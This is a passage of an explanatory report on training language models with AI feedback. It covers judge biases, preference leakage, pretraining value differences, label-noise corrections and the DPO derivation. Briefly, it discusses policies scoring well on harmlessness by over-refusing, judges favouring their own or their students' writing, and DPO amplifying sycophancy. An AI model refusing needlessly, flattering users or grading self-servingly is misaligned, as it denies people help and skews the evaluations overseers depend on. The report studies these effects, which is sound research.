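| Rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues | Reference answers and item weights | That of a commercial chat model | Medical and science questions | Physicians' criteria, applied by an AI judge |

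Human labels can also influence an AI judge through the choice of its prompt. Lee and colleagues tried up to eleven prompts per task, tested each on three to four thousand human-labelled pairs, and used the one that agreed best with the human labels. Their AI labels were therefore tuned to human preferences, even though no human labels were used to train the reward model. They also read about a dozen answers themselves when choosing which version of each trained policy to keep.

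Some developers deliberately include human judgment in AI labeling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human annotators verify a small "gold" set of comparisons, and language models guided by those preferences label a much larger "silver" set. A reward model trains on the silver labels, and its mistakes on the gold set determine which kinds of pairs to label next. A flaw in the gold labels could spread to many more pairs than the annotators saw.

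*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a few human labels to correct many AI labels. On pairs that have both kinds of label, the method computes how much the training loss changes when the AI label replaces the human one, then subtracts that difference from the loss on the full AI-labelled set. In a test on writing positive film reviews, the corrected method beat the starting model in 93.3% of comparisons. Ordinary DPO beat it in 83.9% when trained on the mixed labels and 96.1% when trained on entirely correct labels. However, the "AI" labels in this test were correct labels with 40% flipped at random, and the "human" labels came from GPT-4o-mini. The result shows that the method can remove random error, but a real judge's systematic bias would be a harder test.

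### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of human and AI labels. They trained two reward models on the same pairs of answers, one with the original human labels and one with labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same small policy. For evaluation, three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of answers. On summaries and helpful dialogue, the raters ranked the answers without ties. On harmless dialogue, they marked each answer as harmful or harmless.

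Longer answers can win for their length alone, so the researchers also estimated what each result would have been if the answers were equally long. "Baseline" below means the policy before reinforcement learning.

| | Raw result | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
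| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

Human raters approved of both policies about equally on summaries and helpfulness, but the policies may still behave differently, since policies with different faults can win equally often. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the RLHF policy sometimes invented details, while the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

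The tie on summaries also doesn't show that both policies probably write too much. Both wrote summaries more than a fifth longer than the baseline's, and correcting for length removed over half of each policy's lead over the baseline. Switching to AI labels did not remove the drift towards longer text.

The harmlessness result favours AI labels more clearly, but raters judged only whether an answer was harmful, so a policy could do well by refusing more often. Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant answering every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless.

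A reward model's agreement with human labels did not reliably predict how well the final policy performed. On all three tasks, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% on summaries), yet its policy did as well or better. Training on both sets of labels together did not improve on human labels alone. This suggests that the AI labels did not correct many of the human raters' mistakes, but it was a single experiment on one task.

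AI judges do worse when they predict what a particular person wants. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini saw some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and had to predict the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time and beat chance for 79.2% of buyers. The paper concludes that this accuracy may be useful for preliminary checks but is too low to replace human evaluation.

### How much of the gain comes from a stronger judge

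A different objection is that AI feedback may work mainly by copying a better model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noted that many open models first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preference labels from GPT-4, a stronger model. The second step looked effective, but perhaps only because it was the first time the models had learned from GPT-4.

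To test this, they trained several base models in three ways on the same prompts. The first version was trained on GPT-3.5's answers. The second was trained on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preference labels for the rest. The third was trained on GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 then judged each model's replies to 805 instructions against those of an older OpenAI model.

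Models trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers improved when they were then trained on GPT-4's preference labels, often by more than ten percentage points. But for every base model, imitating GPT-4's answers alone worked as well or better. When models imitated GPT-4 first, adding its labels helped little or not at all. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4. This is surprising because the same model supplied the labels and judged the final results, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences.

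Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on which answers the judge compares. Its labels can only make a policy favour the better of those answers. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, a weak model's typical answer ranked around the 40th percentile and a strong model's around the 80th. Even with 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of its own answers, the weak model performed worse than a model that imitated the strong one, because its pairs contained almost no excellent answers.

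They do not extend the conclusion to human feedback, since people often prefer answers that are better than the ones they would write. Comparisons are usually collected because they are easier than writing answers, but this reason is much weaker when the rater is an AI, since comparing two long answers can take a language model more compute than writing one.

Lee and colleagues' experiments with small judges show that copying a stronger model can't fully explain the gains from AI feedback. Evaluators preferred their summarisation policy to the baseline even when the judge was no larger than the policy. In helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, which scored its own answers from 1 to 10 during training, and evaluators preferred the trained version 66% of the time. No stronger model supplied answers or labels, so the policy must have gained from judgments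 it could already make. Small judges may also improve with a better procedure. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) reports high-quality labels from a 13-billion-parameter judge that first writes its own answer, then uses it as a reference for criticising the others.

These results are compatible with those of Sharma and colleagues. Lee and colleagues did not test whether imitating a stronger model would have worked better, and a developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to imitate. But when the judge is much stronger than the policy, as GPT-4 was compared with most open models of that period, much of what the policy learns from the labels is the judge's own way of answering, including any biases.

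## What AI judges take over from human data and from pretraining

Lee and colleagues improved a dialogue model by training it on the scores it gave to its own answers. This is puzzling, because a model that can recognize good answers could have written them already, and the scores of a model that can't should have been useless. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, links the puzzle to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. So the useful information in AI labels must already be in the model or its instructions, and any flaws in that source will also be in the labels.

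### Knowledge that a model does not use when it writes

Young proposes that the information comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. People wrote most of that text, including arguments about ethics and explanations of why a forum removed a post, so the model learns a good deal about what people consider harmful. But predicting the next word draws on everything the model has learned, most of which has nothing to do with harm. Asking the model directly about harm gives the relevant knowledge more weight.

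Young turns this idea into a linear model. Inside a language model, an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ corresponds to a long list of numbers, $h(x,y)$. Three other lists of the same length, called directions, determine how safe the answer is, how likely the model is to write it, and how the model judges it against another answer:

$$S(x,y) = h(x,y)\cdot v^* + \epsilon$$

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) = h(x,y)\cdot w + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

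$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(h(x,y_1)\cdot v_c - h(x,y_2)\cdot v_c\big)$$

Here $S$ is true safety, $v^*$ is the direction that tracks it, and $\epsilon$ is the part of safety that the model's numbers don't capture. The model writes according to $w$ and judges according to $v_c$, which depends on the constitution $c$.

The third equation is the Bradley–Terry model with $h \cdot v_c$ as the score. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the policy's writing direction is $w + v_c/\beta$, so training adds the judging direction to the original writing direction, and a weaker penalty adds more of it. For small changes, Young proves that average safety rises whenever $v_c \cdot v^*$ is positive, if the numbers in $h$ vary equally and independently across the model's answers; otherwise the condition includes their covariances. This requirement is weak, and the theorem doesn't require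 the stricter condition in the paper's abstract, that the judging direction must be closer to $v^*$ than the writing direction is.

Young gives a two-dimensional example, where the first number measures safety and the second measures everything else. The safety direction is $(1, 0)$. The language model starts out writing according to $(0.1, 0.995)$, so it is almost indifferent to harm. A good constitution gives the judging direction $(0.95, 0.31)$. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes according to the sum, $(1.05, 1.305)$, which becomes $(0.63, 0.78)$ when rescaled to length one, so the weight on safety rises from 0.1 to 0.63. A harmful constitution might give $(-0.8, 0.6)$. The sum is then $(-0.7, 1.595)$, or $(-0.40, 0.92)$ after rescaling, and the trained model prefers unsafe answers. Young warns that such a constitution could look innocent, for example if its principles were about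 being authentic or not being preachy.

What the model represents also limits AI feedback. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between an answer's true safety and the part of it that the model represents. Suppose a judge tries to choose the safer of two answers, safety varies between answers with standard deviation $\sigma_S$, and everything is normally distributed. A judge who knows the true safety gains $\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56\,\sigma_S$ on average over a random choice. An AI judge with a perfect constitution gains only $\rho$ times as much, and it picks the safer answer with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is about 80% when $\rho$ is 0.8. More labels from the same judge do not raise this probability, so it is an inherited limit by this report's definition, except that it comes from pretraining rather than human labels.

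The weak point in Young's argument is the explanation of why models judge better than they write. Young supposes that a small fraction $\eta$ of pretraining text concerns values, so that $w \cdot v^* \approx \eta$, and that the constitution produces a direction with $v_c \cdot v^* \approx 1$. The gap is then about $1 - \eta$. But the second assumption is close to what Young set out to explain, which is that a model asked about harm gives nearly the right answer. Young also assumes that prompts can select directions but doesn't explain how. The paper reports no new experiments.

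There is better evidence that pretraining teaches a model something about harm. Young cites Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction controls refusal in 13 chat models. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The direction was already there in base models, before any safety training. These findings don't show that a written principle makes a judge use this knowledge accurately.

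People also add some new information by writing the constitution. In the two-dimensional example, changing only the constitution moved the final weight on safety from 0.63 to −0.40.

Even if Young's account is right, it covers only some values. A response can be too formal or too informal, and too detailed or not detailed enough, so no single direction means "better" for these qualities. A constitution also can't draw on norms that are rare in the pretraining text or that changed after the text was collected, and Young concludes that developers still need human feedback for them. Two values can also conflict. If helpfulness and harmlessness lie at an angle $\theta$ to each other, the judging directions in their plane that improve both span an angle of $180° - \theta$. This range is 120° when $\theta$ is 60°, but only 30° when $\theta$ is 150°.

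### Values that come with the base model

Models from different companies seem to learn different directions for human values, whereas Young treats what they learn as one direction. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. A reward model begins as a language model, so it starts with what that model has learned.

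The researchers took ten leading reward models from a public leaderboard, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. They had each one score 263 single words as possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The question had 54 versions, half of them about the worst thing instead of the best. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled to measure two kinds of concern. Words such as "success" and "skills" express agency, the pursuit of individual goals, while "love" and "friends" express communion, or relationships with others. The researchers then compared how high the two groups of words ranked.

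The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. An earlier study by the same group had scored every word and word fragment in the vocabulary. Of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based one gave its top score to "Love" and the Llama-based one to "Freedom".

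The difference was there before any reward training. The probabilities that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 assigned to these words followed the same pattern, even in versions that had only been pretrained. The researchers also compared chat versions from the two families in 21 pairings, using models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21, the Llama model gave "Freedom" a higher probability relative to "Love" than the Gemma model did.

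Christian and colleagues trained small reward models from Llama, Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen on the same data with the same settings, to test whether preference data removes the difference. They also examined two reward models that other researchers had trained on far more data.

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed |
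| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 106,000, from another dataset | Shrank with more data; removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs |
| Qwen and either of the others | About 100,000 | Did not close |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by other researchers | More than 630,000 | Still wide |

The last row is hard to interpret because those researchers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, and it may also preserve the base model's values. The whole study also rests mainly on one-word answers, which are very different from the replies that reward models normally score. It has no human baseline, so it can't show which family is closer to what people want. It does show that the same labels can produce reward models with different values.

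A reward model starts from a pretrained model, and the Llama and Gemma results suggest that enough labels can remove much of pretraining's influence. That influence may therefore not be an inherited limit of RLHF, although the Qwen result makes this less certain. With an AI judge, pretraining also shapes the labels. If a judge leans towards answers that celebrate independence, collecting more of its labels won't correct the lean, and a reward model that fits them perfectly will reproduce it. Christian and colleagues did not test judges that compare answers from a prompt, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

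### Which cues sway current judges

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran the same tests for other biases on two AI judges from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They changed each prompt in a way that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the two answers, and counted how often the verdict changed. Some verdicts change even when a judge sees the identical prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happens. For example, if swapping the answers changes 10% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4%, the measured bias is 6 percentage points.

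Answer order affects the newer AI judges much less than the older ones. Swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100, beyond chance, in the two judges from 2024, but at most 6 in the five from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, whereas all five 2026 judges mark them down, even choosing the worse answer when the better one is padded. Emotional tone and invented citations sway the new judges as much as they did the old ones.

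Averaged over the tests, the five newer judges changed 8.6 to 11.3 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o. On these tests, the newer judges were less biased overall than GPT-3.5 Turbo but not clearly less biased than GPT-4o. They reacted less than GPT-4o to answer order but more to some other cues.

Some of what the tests count as bias may be good judgment. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the padding and the emotional versions, and may have made the answers less clear as well as changing their tone. A judge might also be right to mark down an answer with a made-up citation.

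Human raters tend to approve of long answers. Some recent AI judges do not have that bias and punish padding instead, but training on their labels could make answers too short. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), however, tested judges that read images as well as text, and found that some strongly favoured longer answers and that length swayed them more than order did. Developers have to measure the length bias of the judge they use, since even its direction varies between judges.

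These tests can't show where a bias came from, because commercial judges have been pretrained and usually also trained on human preferences, and their makers don't publish the data. Lukassen and colleagues found signs that further training can add a bias. Telling Qwen3.8-27B that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. The same claim changed 26 and 27 per 100 in two models that other companies had derived from it to return decisions without writing text. The cause may be the new output format rather than the training, because the experiment did not separate the two.

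Judges may also favour their own writing, which Lukassen and colleagues did not test. MM-JudgeBias reports that its judges tended to give their own answers higher scores. Those scores alone are weak evidence of favouritism because a judge's own text may really be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can count how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work of this kind, along with studies that link the preference to how predictable the judge finds a text. If predictability is the cause, a judge should also favour text from other models that write the way it does.

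### Judges that grade their own students

Many models learn to write like a judge because developers train them on text the judge produced. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the judge then favours these models. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of a small model on each set of answers. Each copy is a student of the model that wrote its training data. They then compared the students in pairs, with the teachers as judges.

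Their score measures how much better a student does when judged by its own teacher than by the other student's teacher. A student with win rates of $a$ under its own teacher and $b$ under the other scores $(a-b)/(a+b)$, and the researchers averaged this over both students. For example, a student that wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other scores 24%.

That is about what they found for students of GPT-4o and Gemini. They also varied how the judge influenced the student, using Mistral 7B as the small model throughout.

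| How the judge's influence reached the student | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the judge's answers | 23.6% |
| Fine-tuning on answers by an earlier student of the judge, to new prompts | 22.3% |
| Fine-tuning on answers by a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| DPO on the judge's preference labels | 5.2% |
| A few of the judge's answers as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

Labels passed on much less of the judge's taste than text did, which makes sense because a label only marks which of another model's answers is better. But the 5.2% figure comes from a single pair of teachers after one round of training, and it is the average of 7.7% on one set of questions and 2.7% on another. The result for earlier students is more worrying for developers who reuse synthetic data, because the judge favoured these students almost as strongly as its direct students even though it had written none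 of the text they learned from.

The effect did not appear between every pair of teachers. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, the scores were close to zero with both small models tested, and all the large scores involved Gemini. The score only measures differences between two judges, so GPT-4o and Llama may favour each other's students as much as their own.

In these experiments, students seem to learn mostly style from their teachers. A simple classifier could identify which of three teachers a student had learned from 82% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing, but the judges did no better than chance at recognising their students. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for one pair of teachers fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. The experiments don't show whether a teacher's values or factual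 errors are passed on in the same way.

This is a reason to reconsider the test by Sharma, Keh and colleagues, in which training on GPT-4's answers worked at least as well as training on its labels. GPT-4 was also the evaluator. If judges are biased much more toward models trained on their text than toward models trained on their labels, part of the advantage of imitation may have come from GPT-4's bias toward its own style.

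### Why asking the judge again does not help

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and of AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. To see why the difference matters, suppose each human rater picks the better answer 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. An AI judge is right on 85% of pairs. On the other 15%, the worse answer sounds better, and the judge always picks it.

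| Labels per pair | Majority of human raters is right | Majority of the judge's verdicts is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 85% |
| 3 | 78% | 85% |
| 7 | 87% | 85% |
| 25 | 98% | 85% |

With one label per pair, the judge is clearly better. It takes seven raters to overtake it, and few developers pay for seven.

However, human errors are not independent either, because an answer that sounds better than it is will fool people too. Suppose each rater is right only 40% of the time on those same 15% of pairs and about 75% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%. A majority vote of 25 raters is then right on nearly all of the ordinary pairs but only 15% of the deceptive ones, or 87% overall. Adding more raters lowers the overall figure towards 85%, the same as the judge's. The advantage of human raters in the first version of the example came entirely from the assumption that they make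 different mistakes.

Real judges resemble the one in the example. Lukassen and colleagues tested five 2026 judges on a set of real user questions, and the judges gave the same verdict on 91% to 98% of prompts when shown them again. (The people in the small ChatGPT-history test repeated their own choices 68% of the time, though on a different task.) But the judges' verdicts matched the dataset's labels on only 72% to 80% of prompts. Some of those labels are probably wrong or arbitrary, so the judges' true accuracy may be higher. Either way, asking again would change few verdicts, so it could not bring them much closer to the labels.

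A panel of different judges would help if they made different mistakes, but Lukassen and colleagues found some evidence that their mistakes overlap. Besides the seven judges, they tested eight models that return only a probability for each option, and compared which prompts led each group to change its verdict when a misleading cue appeared. Prompts that swayed one group tended to sway the other, with a correlation of 0.95. Some overlap was to be expected, because five of the eight models derive from Qwen, which was also one of the judges. The researchers also suggest that rewriting may have changed the quality of some answers, in which case the judges were right to change their verdicts.

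### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

A small number of human labels might remove a judge's bias even if more AI labels can't. Liu and colleagues note that many systems keep some human supervision for this reason. The simplest way to use the human labels is to measure the bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. People label 1,000 of these pairs, chosen at random, and pick the longer answer in 56% of them. The judge picks it in 71% of the same 1,000, so it overstates the preference for length by 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 55% for the full set.

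The correction removes the bias but adds only a little precision. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, the judge disagreed with human labels on 22% of pairs even with its best prompt. At that rate, the corrected estimate above has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 from the 1,000 human labels alone. The 100,000 AI labels therefore add as much precision as about 200 more human labels would. They would add far more if the judge agreed with people nearly all the time.

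Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss and prove how well the resulting policy does. Leaving out constants, its average reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\,d}{n}} + \sqrt{d}\,E\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of AI labels, $n$ is the number of human labels, $d$ is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people and $C$ measures how flexible the policy is. The first term shrinks as a developer buys more AI labels, which is cheap. The second shrinks only with more human labels or a judge that agrees with people more often. The third appears when the human-labelled answers came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. The method then has to reweight the human-labelled pairs, and $E$ is the error in the weights.

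This guarantee holds only if the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the human-labelled pairs cover the same kinds of answers as the rest. If people label only short factual replies, the correction can't fix the judge's errors on long essays. The "best policy" in the bound is the one that perfect human labels would produce, so it keeps all the biases of the people who gave them. If raters are fooled by the same deceptive answers as the judge, the two agree on those pairs, and the method doesn't correct the judge's errors there.

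Xia and colleagues propose a second method that does not need the Bradley–Terry model. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference model's. Errors in the AI judge's preference probabilities and in the reweighting affect the method's guarantee only through their product, so their combined effect is limited if either one is small.

Their film-review test used random label errors, the easiest kind to correct. In a harder test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model supplied the cheap labels and a 30-billion-parameter model stood in for the human raters. The small model's errors presumably followed some pattern. The table shows how often an AI evaluator rated each trained policy's answer above a reference answer.

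| Task and source of the cheap labels | DPO on mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO on entirely good labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 40% of labels flipped at random | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, 40% of labels flipped at random | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from the small model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In the dialogue test with random errors, the correction recovered 92% of the performance lost to bad labels. With the small model's labels it recovered 60%, although the share of wrong labels was almost the same, at 38%. The answers and the evaluator also differed between the two tests, so the comparison is rough. The second method recovered only 29% of the lost performance on summaries with random errors, and 21% when one language model supplied the cheap labels and another the good ones.

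## How DPO turns preference pairs into a trained model

DPO does not need a separate reward model because the reward gap between two answers can be calculated from how often the optimal RLHF policy and the reference model give each one. Rafailov and colleagues adjust the policy until the reward gaps calculated this way fit the preference labels.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model. For a prompt $x$, define a new distribution over answers:

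$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. With this definition, the objective for one prompt becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

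The first term on the right does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model has three possible answers to the South African question:

| Answer | Reference model | Reward | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaphosa | 20% | 1.5 | 44.4% |
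| Zuma | 50% | 0.5 | 40.8% |
| "I don't know" | 30% | 0 | 14.8% |

Here $Z$ is 2.02. For a real language model, nobody can calculate it, because the sum runs over every possible text. DPO gets around this by solving the first equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. In the table, $\ln(44.4/20) \approx 0.8$ and $\ln(40.8/50) \approx -0.2$, which differ by 1, as the rewards do.

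The last step replaces $\pi^*$, which is unknown, with the policy $\pi$ that the developer is training. The loss for a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ is then

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO uses the reward model's loss but replaces the reward model's score with the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$.

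### One update, worked through

Training changes the policy in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

In the DPO gradient, the bracketed term makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor in front of it sets the size of the change, which is largest when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

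Partway through training, with $\beta$ still 1, the policy answers the same question with Ramaphosa 30% of the time, Zuma 40% and "I don't know" 30%. The implicit rewards are $\ln(30/20) \approx 0.41$ for Ramaphosa and $\ln(40/50) \approx -0.22$ for Zuma, a gap of 0.63. The implied probability that raters choose Ramaphosa is therefore $\sigma(0.63) \approx 0.65$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.65 \approx 0.43$. The weight is $1 - 0.65 = 0.35$.

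If the policy stored a separate adjustable number for each answer, the update would add 0.35 times the learning rate to Ramaphosa's number, subtract the same amount from Zuma's and leave the third unchanged. With a learning rate of 1, the probabilities become about 42%, 28% and 30%. Nearly all of the preferred answer's gain comes from the rejected one. A neural network does not store a separate number for each answer, and this can lead to a much worse result.

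### What the derivation takes for granted

The derivation needs four conditions, and RLHF shares them only in part.

| Condition | In DPO | In RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model | Needed | Needed |
| The model can express the right solution | The policy must be able to express any distribution | The reward model must express the scores, and the policy the optimum |
| The pairs cover the relevant answers | Needed, because the loss sees no other answers | Needed for accurate scores, but the KL penalty also applies to answers outside the pairs |
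| Training reaches the optimum | Needed for the KL penalty to hold | Needed for the best policy, but the penalty acts throughout |

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when preferences break the Bradley–Terry model, as long as some set of finite scores fits the labels best. Both methods therefore reach the same compromise when raters have circular preferences.

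It matters which answers the pairs cover, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the two answers in each pair. If every pair compares Ramaphosa with Zuma, a policy that gives them probabilities of 40% and 20% has the same loss as one that gives them 4% and 2% and produces some other answer 94% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the pairs come from the reference model. Developers who use a public dataset often can't meet this condition, so the paper recommends first fine-tuning the reference model on the dataset's preferred answers.

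Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL penalty only at the optimum, not during training. The optimum can be very far from the reference model. If 90% of raters would prefer the same answer in a pair and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving that answer rather than the other by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. A long answer can spread this change over hundreds of words, but a developer who stops training before the optimum gets a policy that the derivation doesn't describe.

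### Wrong labels

The DPO loss doesn't depend on whether a label is right. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair gets the same weight of $\beta/2$, whether a rater judged it by length or an expert judged it by checking the facts.

Later in training, a mistaken label can have a larger effect on the policy than a correct one. If the rater in the example above had clicked on the Zuma answer by accident, the loss would be 1.06 instead of 0.43, and the weight 0.65 instead of 0.35. Both are higher because the policy has learned from other pairs to favour Ramaphosa, and the update is computed as if the policy were wrong and the label right. Reward models have the same weakness, since their loss has the same form.

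If the mistakes are random, correct labels eventually outweigh them, but this can take many more pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that accuracy barely drops when there are enough pairs and the model's internal representations clearly separate the two kinds of example. In harder cases, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of flipped labels. Compared with having no flipped labels, that means 1.6 times as many pairs at 10% flipped, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B learned whether to endorse statements expressing some attitude, and its accuracy held up under more flipped labels when the attitude was better separated. These tests used single-word choices, which are much simpler than judging long answers.

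In tests on written answers, performance falls steadily as more preference labels are wrong. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flipped labels at random and measured how often each trained model beat its supervised starting point. It also tested Dr.DPO, a DPO variant designed to tolerate errors.

| Task and method | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
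|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Dialogue, Dr.DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Summaries, Dr.DPO | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |

DPO still improved the model when 40% of the labels were wrong. Dr.DPO's performance dropped less than DPO's, but on summaries it was already 15 points ahead before any labels were flipped. The added errors therefore don't explain all of its lead, although the rest may reflect errors in the original labels.

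A developer who knows the error rate can correct for it in the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a method called rDPO, which replaces the loss for each pair with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\, L(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

where $L(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss and $L(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on correct labels. At an error rate of 50% the denominator is zero, because the labels then carry no information.

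Other methods try to identify individual labeling errors. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the policy's implicit rewards to estimate whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to labels that look wrong. In its tests, with 30% of the training labels flipped, ordinary DPO won only 34.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels, while its method and PLC-DPO both averaged about 54%. At most half of the labels it flagged had actually been flipped, so it reduces their weight instead of reversing them.

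All these corrections rely on errors being random, or at least unusual, because a label looks suspicious when it conflicts with most of the data. If most raters share a preference for long answers, the suspicious labels are the ones that favour a short, correct answer, and a method that discounts them would strengthen the bias. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests a somewhat harder case by flipping labels according to length, which creates a bias towards shorter answers, but it adds this bias to data that otherwise favoured longer ones.

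With unlimited labels, DPO also amplifies a small bias towards sycophancy as much as RLHF does, because the two methods share the same optimum.

### Labels that never vary

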